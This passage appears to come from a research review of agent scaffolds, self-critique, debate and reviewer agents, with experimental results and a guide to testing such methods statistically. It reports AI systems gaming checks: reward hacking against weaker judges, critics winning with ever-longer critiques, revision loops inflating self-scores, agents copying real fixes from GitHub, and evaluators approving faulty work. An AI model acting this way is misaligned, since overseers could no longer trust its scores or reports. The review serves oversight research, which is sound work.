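Among the Claude models, the prediction held at Level 1 but failed at Level 2. Opus, the strongest of them, scored 56 per cent at Level 2 with ReAct and 84 per cent with planner-actor-rater, a reduction of almost two thirds in its errors. At Level 1, Opus already scored 83 per cent with ReAct, so the questions may have been too easy to show how much a better scaffold could help it.

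A large gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds can arise because the worst one hurts the model, not because the best one helps. Haiku's gap at Level 1 was large because it scored only 22.6 per cent with planner-then-executor. Not all strong models gained as much as Opus. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, planner-actor-rater's lead over ReAct was small and could have been due to chance.

Three problems make it hard to attribute the 28-point gain to planning or review. First, Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off. A separate planning call may have replaced the thinking these models would normally do before acting. If so, the experiment measured the benefit of thinking before acting, which their developers had already trained them to do.

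Second, the tools differed. The two scaffolds with planning had web search and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate step by step. ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. The search tool may explain some of that difference and some of the gain in accuracy.

Third, a server error at Anthropic ended many runs early, mainly Level 2 runs in which Opus or Sonnet used a scaffold with planning. Counting the lost runs as wrong cuts Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. The 28-point figure is accurate only if the lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. It is too high if the error occurred mostly on difficult questions.

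The two scaffolds with planning had identical tools, so comparing them is a better test of the rater. On Level 2, Gemini scored 75.2 per cent with the rater and 86.0 per cent without it. For Opus, the two scaffolds had similar advantages over ReAct in a statistical model covering both levels. The rater may have helped agents recover from mistakes. Averaged across models at Level 2, 57 per cent of planner-actor-rater runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer, compared with 51 per cent for planner-then-executor. Overall, though, the experiment supports planning and good tools more strongly than it supports review.

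### What a reviewer adds

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested review more directly. A reviewing agent reads each action the working agent proposes and, before it runs, either approves it or replaces it with a slightly corrected version. The reviewer can't see hidden solutions or test results. In one condition, it also has private guidance that the researchers developed from failures on training tasks in the same field. This guidance includes warnings, useful methods and lessons.

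| Tasks | Model | No review | Review alone | Review with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Using several apps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| Using several apps | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Planning chemical synthesis | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
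| Planning chemical synthesis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |

Review alone added 0.6 points on average, which is too small a gain to be meaningful with 56 to 100 test items per field. Review with guidance added 12.5 points. Building the same guidance into the working agent's scaffold, without a reviewer, added 9.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the guidance. This fits the earlier results on self-correction, where a second look rarely helped much without new information.

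Guided review helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, less than it helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Averaged over the three fields, it added 7.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and removed 31 per cent of its errors, compared with 17.8 points and 45 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17 points in chemistry, where it had failed half the tasks. Review also takes extra calls, and these figures do not show whether a second independent attempt would have done as well.

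A reviewer can also hold back doubtful results. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested planning and final checks separately in simulated customer service for a shop. To isolate the effect of the plans' content, it compared plans written in advance for each task with a placebo of shuffled policy text of the same length. The real plans raised success by 7.2 points, although the margin of error put the gain anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. A verifier, which could read the finished conversation but not act, rejected 61 per cent of wrong outcomes and 17 per cent of right ones, for less than a cent per check.

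The next table applies the verifier's two rates to agents of different strengths, for 1,000 jobs each.

| Agent's success rate | Wrong outcomes stopped | Right outcomes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 305 | 85 |
| 80% | 122 | 136 |
| 90% | 61 | 153 |

With the weakest of these agents, the verifier blocks far more wrong outcomes than right ones. With the strongest, it is worth using only if letting a wrong outcome through does more than 2.5 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That could be true of a refund the shop can't reverse, but probably not of a draft email. A verifier that uses the same model as the agent may also improve when the agent does, so the benefit might not fall this quickly.

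### Anthropic's evaluator for building software

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a scaffold that builds whole applications. A planner turns a request of a few sentences into a detailed specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result by clicking through the application in a browser and checking the server and database. In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on criteria for the finished feature, and one stage had 27. If the work fell short on any of several grades, the evaluator sent it back with a list of faults.

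The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work. Separation alone did not fix this. At first, the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It took the engineer several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions to get reasonable grades. But a separate evaluator was easier to make strict than the generator was.

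The first comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. A single agent produced a program whose games did not respond to the player. The full scaffold produced a playable game, with some faults, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covers one request judged by one person, and the single agent did not have a similar budget. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the evaluator was not the only difference.

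The grading criteria can also help before any review. In a related experiment on web design, both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and even the first designs were noticeably better than those made without the criteria. Later rounds generally improved the designs, but the engineer sometimes preferred one from the middle of a run to the last.

The scaffold became simpler as the models improved. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish too soon when it seemed to be nearing its input limit, so the scaffold periodically restarted the agent and passed along notes. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, and the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the division into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The engineer kept the planner because without it the model built applications with fewer features.

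A music program built with the simpler version took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as clips that users could not drag along the timeline and a record button that did not record anything. On easier parts of a build, which Opus 4.6 could handle alone, the evaluator had become unnecessary. According to the account, an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone.

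Anthropic concludes from this that, in general, each component of a scaffold "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Those assumptions can stop being true when a new model arrives, but it was hard to tell in advance which ones no longer held. The engineer first cut too much of the scaffold and lost performance, and found out which parts still mattered only by removing them one at a time.

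### Which parts fade?

The parts of a scaffold that tell a model how to work are the most likely to lose value as models improve. Required plans, fixed stages and special tools for simple file operations helped weaker models, but stronger ones often did as well or better without them. Developers can also speed up this loss by training a scaffold's benefits into a model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on records of work that a guided reviewer had corrected. Its average success rate without the reviewer or guidance rose from 23.3 to 44.3 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the untrained model using the specialised scaffold. The training and test tasks came from the same three fields, so this does not show that the gains would carry over to other work.

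Scaffold parts that give a model access to information or more working memory should stay useful longer. Even a better model has to ask a customer what they want, or press a button to find out whether it works. Memory management helps as long as a job exceeds the model's input limit. A larger limit may make it unnecessary for today's tasks, but stronger models will also take on longer ones.

The value of review depends on what information the reviewer can get and how hard the task is. In *Harness-Zero*, a second model call with no new information added almost nothing, even for models that still made many errors. Reviewers that could test an application or use specialised guidance helped, mainly on tasks that the model often failed. The GAIA results don't show whether a rater or a required plan helps the strongest models more than weaker ones. Testing this would require repeating the experiment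 with reasoning switched on and the same tools in every scaffold.

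## Do self-critique and debate make models safer or easier to oversee?

A reviewer that doesn't make an agent more accurate might still stop it from doing harm or help a person check its work. Researchers have studied critique, revision and debate for both purposes. Safety research tries to make answers less harmful, while oversight research tries to help a person or a weaker model judge work that they could not have done themselves. A method can meet one aim and miss another. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and a debate can help a judge spot a false claim without making either debater better at the task.

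### Revisions as training data

The best-known use of self-critique for safety is in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for making a model less harmful without human labels for harm. The method's critique-and-revision stage has four steps.

1. **Draft.** A model trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to draw out a harmful reply, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
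2. **Critique.** The program picks one of 16 written principles at random, and the model explains how its reply falls short.
3. **Revise.** The model rewrites the reply to remove the harmful content. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a new random principle each time.
4. **Train.** The researchers train another model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In a later stage, a model compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

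Self-Refine critiques each answer when the user asks for it, so the user waits and pays for every critique. Constitutional AI runs the critiques during training. The developer pays for them once, for about 183,000 requests, and the finished model gives the safer reply in a single call. A bad revision also does less harm as one of hundreds of thousands of training examples than as an answer sent to a user.

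When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did about as well as they had with it. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. An instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough to improve them. Each round of revision raised the replies' harmlessness, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, but lowered their helpfulness.

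*Reflect* (2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches by revising answers against written principles during use and keeping the results as training data.

### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether models avoid bias when told to. The term "self-correction" is slightly misleading, because the models received the instruction before answering and did not revise a draft. One benchmark was BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "can't be determined".

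Larger models were more biased without the instruction. The instruction reduced bias in models with at least 22 billion parameters, and the effect usually grew with size. Combined with some written reasoning, it cut the bias score of the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, by 84 per cent. But this combination could overcorrect. In a test on law school admissions, the largest model was initially 3 points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, but 7 points more likely after the instruction and reasoning.

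The threshold of 22 billion parameters comes from one family of models, in which the next size down was 13 billion. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes this threshold, but *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. Both could be right, since an instruction may change what a model writes even if the model can't recognise harm. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives some support to this reading. It found that self-correction prompts shift a model's internal activity, and that adding the same shift directly could change behaviour more than the prompts did.

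Later methods do check answers at the time of use. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), three small open models paused to check their text as they wrote, and attempts to elicit harmful text succeeded less often when they checked more times. In *RedDebate* (2025), models that debated and kept a memory of earlier lessons gave fewer unsafe responses than models that criticised themselves against fixed rules, with the same number of revisions. *Statutory AI* (2026) supplied the relevant articles of law for a single round of critique, and two AI judges preferred the results to revisions based on general principles. In each of the last two comparisons, the better method gave the model more specific guidance.

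Self-critique has little to correct in models that already rarely comply with harmful requests. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained to reflect on written principles with the same model without that training. Both complied with harmful requests only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the time. These rates were too low for this set of attacks to show a difference, though a harder set might.

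### What a critic does to safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest test of scaffolds and safety. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six leading models and analysed 60,112 of them. Each model answered the same questions in four ways: directly, with a ReAct loop, with a critic, and with "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts for separate calls and merges their answers. The critic was the same model with a different prompt. It looked for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the model could then revise its answer once.

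On average across four benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.0 per cent with the critic and 75.1 per cent with ReAct. These differences are too small to matter in practice, but some of the changes within the average were larger.

| Test | Direct | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, passage does not give the answer | 96.8% right | 98.6% right |
| BBQ, passage gives the answer | 84.9% right | 67.9% right |
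| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 83.5% right | 87.6% right |
| Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 30.9% | 32.0% |

The critic removed about a quarter of the errors on TruthfulQA. But it more than doubled the errors on bias questions where the passage states the answer, because it made the models say too often that the answer couldn't be determined. For example, if the passage says that the grandson was struggling with the app, a model can name him without relying on a stereotype. Ganguli and colleagues had seen a similar overcorrection in much older models.

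Gringras then varied the critic's instructions but kept the number of calls at four. With mild instructions, accuracy on BBQ changed by less than 4 points for every model. The next table shows the effect of strict instructions, which had the critic look for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | BBQ, direct | BBQ, strict review | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, strict review | TruthfulQA errors removed |
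|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 89.7% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 79.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 87.7% | 69.0% | 87.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 91.7% | 59% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 39% |

Strict review helped all six models on TruthfulQA and hurt them all on BBQ. It had the least effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had only about five errors to fix on TruthfulQA and rarely abandoned a correct answer on BBQ. Gemini 3 Pro also started above 90 per cent on TruthfulQA, but strict review removed as large a share of its errors as it did for the weaker DeepSeek V3.2. A strong model can therefore still benefit from a targeted instruction if it makes the kind of errors the instruction describes.

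Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, but much of this loss came from changes to the question format. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. Putting them back recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four of the five models that Gringras retested, and none for Llama 4. Changing a question from multiple choice to an open answer can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points, although Gringras also had to score the two formats differently. In a separate test that kept the format and gave every call the full question, merging three answers left 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers safe or correct, the same number as direct prompting.

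These benchmarks cover bias, flattery, false beliefs and needless refusals. They don't show how a critic would affect a model that was trying to deceive its users, or an agent that could damage something.

### Reviewers and safety leads in agent teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose work could cause harm. In the main task, a team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program within the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

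A manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The gap was not always wider with a stronger model. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

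Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: assigned reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, worked better, though results varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

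The likely reason is that agents in a team kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice missed cases and try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task. Eight modules can each work correctly and pass review without anyone noticing that the combined program sends sick patients home.

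The safety score in this study measures which of two incompatible goals the agents chose, so a low score is not exactly an error. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not make them test more often. All five models were versions of Claude.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a method of oversight. In its original form, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, which earns the reward in training. The hope is that honest arguments will usually win. This rests on the premise, described by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

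Debate can make a judge's job easier by narrowing a dispute to one small point. Suppose one model says that the chest in the gem problem holds 595 gems and another says 560. A judge who couldn't solve the problem would not know which to believe. But if the first model points out that its opponent counted 245 emeralds, the judge only has to check whether twice 140 is 245. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved more generally that with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but that may take far too long to work through in practice. Actual models don't debate perfectly, however, and judges make mistakes.

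Debate could help an overseer even if it produces no more correct answers than voting does, or it could improve accuracy without helping the overseer. Tests that compare the two methods use copies of a model with equal knowledge and count their correct answers, but an overseer needs to know whether to trust an answer from a stronger model. Voting helps little with this because it gives the overseer no argument to check. If training has taught the model to give persuasive wrong answers, its copies may all vote for the same wrong answer, whereas debate rewards a critic for exposing the error.

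In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe two 2024 studies that reached different conclusions about how much debate helps judges. Khan and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects, or none, when the judge could read everything. Some of the gain that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

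The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. These studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a consultant that defends only answers it has reached itself. In their version of debate, a model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The table shows the change relative to consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

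| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not significant. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. In the other three pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. During training, approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic's advantage over the judge may explain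 why debate helped in some pairings and not others, but five pairings are too few to confirm this. If it does, debate would keep its value with stronger models as long as the critic remains better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, using pairs of claims about little-known technologies. In each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true claim and another argued for the false one.

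| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant. People started below 50 per cent because the researchers made sure about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Hearing from a single consultant did not help them, and even after a debate they did only moderately better than chance.

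Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so this was not quite the situation that debate is meant for. The result for Gemma is more worrying, because it was the weakest judge in the table and did no better than chance with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests an alternative for weak judges, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

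### Training against a judge

Irving proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have tested it only on finished models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure called reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

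In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak was 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when training used the true answers. Being able to continue training without losing accuracy matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The debate version also learned more slowly, which may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer.

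The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, although a short critique may leave out detail that the judge needs.

### When a model grades its own revisions

A revision loop can produce reward hacking without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model edited essays and scored them, using separate prompts, while human raters scored the same essays by the same criteria. Over repeated rounds, the model's scores rose but the human ratings did not keep pace. Each revision responded to the evaluator's comments, so the essays came to match what the evaluator scored highly. When a model scores its own text, a rising score is therefore poor evidence that self-critique has improved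 the text.

A test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of coding agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to raise their score on an easy-to-run test. In 73.8 per cent of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8 per cent on another, the score improved but performance on the real task did not.

Models may also favour their own writing from the start. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models recognise and prefer their own text, and that models better at recognising it prefer it more strongly. Some of this preference may be deserved. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model compared with a much weaker rival should prefer its own answers. Suppose a model's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs and it chooses its own in 90. At least ten of those choices are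 mistakes, but most of the rest may be sound. For a self-critique loop, the 20 pairs in which the other answer is better matter most, because a biased judge would keep the worse text.

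## How should a claim for a new self-critique method be tested?

Suppose a company sells a layer of prompts that works with any model. The first call proposes an answer, the second objects to it, and the third revises it. The company reports that the layer raises a model's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent on 500 short-answer questions. The objections may have helped, but the gain could also come from the extra tokens, the second attempt, the wording of the prompts or luck. A good test has a separate arm, or comparison group, for each of the first three alternatives and enough questions to make luck an unlikely explanation.

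### Six arms

| Arm | What the model does | What beating this arm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Answers once | The method helps at all |
| Single answer, equal token allowance | Answers once, with room for as many tokens as the method uses and a prompt to work carefully | Three calls do better than longer working in one |
| Self-consistency at equal cost | Answers several times and takes a vote | Objecting is a better use of tokens than trying again |
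| Re-asking without a critique | Answers, then revises its answer with no objection to read | The objection adds something to a second look |
| Irrelevant critique | Revises after reading an objection to a different question's answer | The content of the objection matters |
| Full method | Answers, objects and revises | – |

The re-asking arm follows *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), which defines the gain from critique as a pipeline's score with a critic minus its score without one. The irrelevant critique works like the unrelated arguments in *The Cost of Consensus*. It is needed because almost any added text can change a score. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), adding a sentence with no useful content raised a coding agent's success rate by 7.2 points.

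*Form, Not Content?* requires a method to beat a baseline without feedback and then a placebo. In one of its tests, small coding models had four attempts at each of 40 hard cases. They passed the visible tests in 10 cases with guidance drawn from real errors and in 12 with the placebo. But an irrelevant objection used as a placebo can confuse a model and lower its score, which would make a real objection look useful by comparison. The full method therefore also has to beat simply asking the model again.

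No arm of the test may use oracle labels to decide when to revise or stop, or have any other access to the answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first gave coding agents web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and took the agents offline. The company should also write its prompts using questions that are not in the test, and name its main comparison before the test, as the GAIA study of scaffolds did.

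### What counts as equal cost?

Two papers from 2024 argued that these tests should account for compute. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. It compared a vote over 20 answers with a debate of 18 calls and a version of Reflexion that could use up to 19. The vote usually scored highest on four of the five benchmarks and did about as well as the other methods on HotpotQA. However, Mirzaei points out that the study used only 100 questions per benchmark and reported no margins of error, which would have been about 3 to 8 points.

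Wang and colleagues measured budgets in calls, tokens and money, and the choice of unit can change the comparison a lot. Suppose a question in our example has 100 tokens, an answer 400 and an objection 250. Leaving aside the instructions, the model writes 1,050 tokens and reads 1,350 when it uses the method, because it rereads the earlier text on each call. For a fresh answer, it writes 400 and reads 100. The method uses as many tokens as 2.6 fresh answers if we count only the tokens written, or 4.8 if we count them all. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the method costs as much as 3.1 fresh answers.

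A self-critique method may use as much compute as 2.6 answers, but a vote needs a whole number of answers. To compare the two at equal compute, Mirzaei drew 16 answers to each question and used random subsets to estimate the accuracy of smaller votes. This gave a curve of accuracy against compute, from which Mirzaei could read the vote's accuracy at the exact amount of compute each method used.

When a program can check the answer, the baseline should be repeated attempts rather than a vote. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared published coding agents with much simpler ones on HumanEval. One simple agent tried again whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem, raising the temperature slightly each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best complex agent. Reflexion cost over 50 per cent more than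 this simple agent, and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions, cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had not shown that reflection or debugging caused their gains, though these techniques might still help on harder tasks.

The number of tokens used per solved task reflects both token use and success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, calculate it by dividing all the tokens an agent uses, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks it solves. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to about 40 times. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold solved 48 per cent of the tasks at 28,000 tokens per solved task, and OpenCode solved 50 per cent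 at 1.15 million.

That is an extreme case, and some of the difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in two scaffolds each. Success rates differed by about one point, and cost per solved task differed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Liu and Han found cost differences from under 10 per cent to three or four times, depending on the model.

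The average number of tokens per right answer can understate how many tokens an improvement takes. In our example, a single call generates 500 tokens for each right answer, and the full method generates 1,280. But the full method generates 65,000 more tokens on every 100 questions and gets only two more right, so each extra right answer takes 32,500 tokens.

### Is a 2-point gain more than luck?

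Suppose the method repairs 20 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones on the 500 questions, compared with a single answer. If it had no real effect, each of these 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(30, 20) + C(30, 21) + … + C(30, 30)] ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.10

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 changes. This is a two-sided sign test, also called McNemar's exact test when applied to paired right and wrong answers. A useless method would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence. The same rates on 1,000 questions would be much more convincing, as the table shows.

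| Questions | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 60 | 50 | 2 | 0.39 |

A method that changes many answers in both directions needs a larger test to confirm the same net gain than one that changes few. The company should therefore publish how many wrong answers the method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, as well as the accuracy with and without the method.

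The sign test works only if both arms answer the same questions and the researchers compare them question by question. A question that is hard for one arm is usually hard for the other, and pairing removes this shared variation. In our example, the paired gain has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The margin would be 4.9 points if we treated the two accuracies, 80 and 82 per cent, as independent. Across 40 comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

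Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. For one answer per question, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, it becomes:

n = 7.85 × v ÷ δ²

Here the gain, δ, is 0.02. The variance, v, measures how much the change varies between questions, where a repaired answer counts as +1, a spoiled answer as −1 and any other as 0. With 4 per cent of answers repaired and 2 per cent spoiled, v is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596, and n is about 1,170. A test with 500 questions would miss a real gain of this size more than half the time. Questions about the same passage each add less information, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark that Miller examined.

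Testing the method against five other arms also makes it more likely to beat at least one by luck. If the company would advertise a win over any one of them, it should correct for this, for example with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the five p-values by five, the next smallest by four and so on. The company doesn't need the correction if it claims success only when the method beats all five.

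### Why run the same test again?

Models can give different answers when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

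Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the best of five runs would be about 1.7 points above the agent's average. A developer who reported only the best run could therefore show most of a 2-point gain without improving the agent.

Reruns also show how many answers would change by chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on 45 difficult coding tasks. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. In our test, the researchers should run every arm several times and average the results for each question before comparing arms.

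However, more runs cannot replace more questions. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would only cut it to 6.6 points, because the 198 questions are still just a sample of the possible questions.

### Does the gain survive a stronger model?

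The company says its method works with any model, so testing it on one model is not enough. The test should include models of at least three levels of strength and from at least two families, on tasks that leave the strongest model clear room to improve. The results should give the gain both in percentage points and as the share of errors removed, because a stronger model makes fewer errors to begin with.

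Testing only one model can even give the wrong answer about whether a method helps or hurts. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. On Game of 24, it did much worse than voting when the model was GPT-3.5 but much better when it was GPT-4, even with equal compute. Each method also needs its own test, as Mirzaei's results with three sizes of Qwen2.5 show. On GSM8K, having the smallest model pick the best of eight answers did much worse than a vote over them, but with the 7-billion-parameter model the gap was only 2.0 points, which could be chance. At that size, Self-Refine was still significantly worse than a vote using the same compute. All three models came from one family, so these results may not hold for others.

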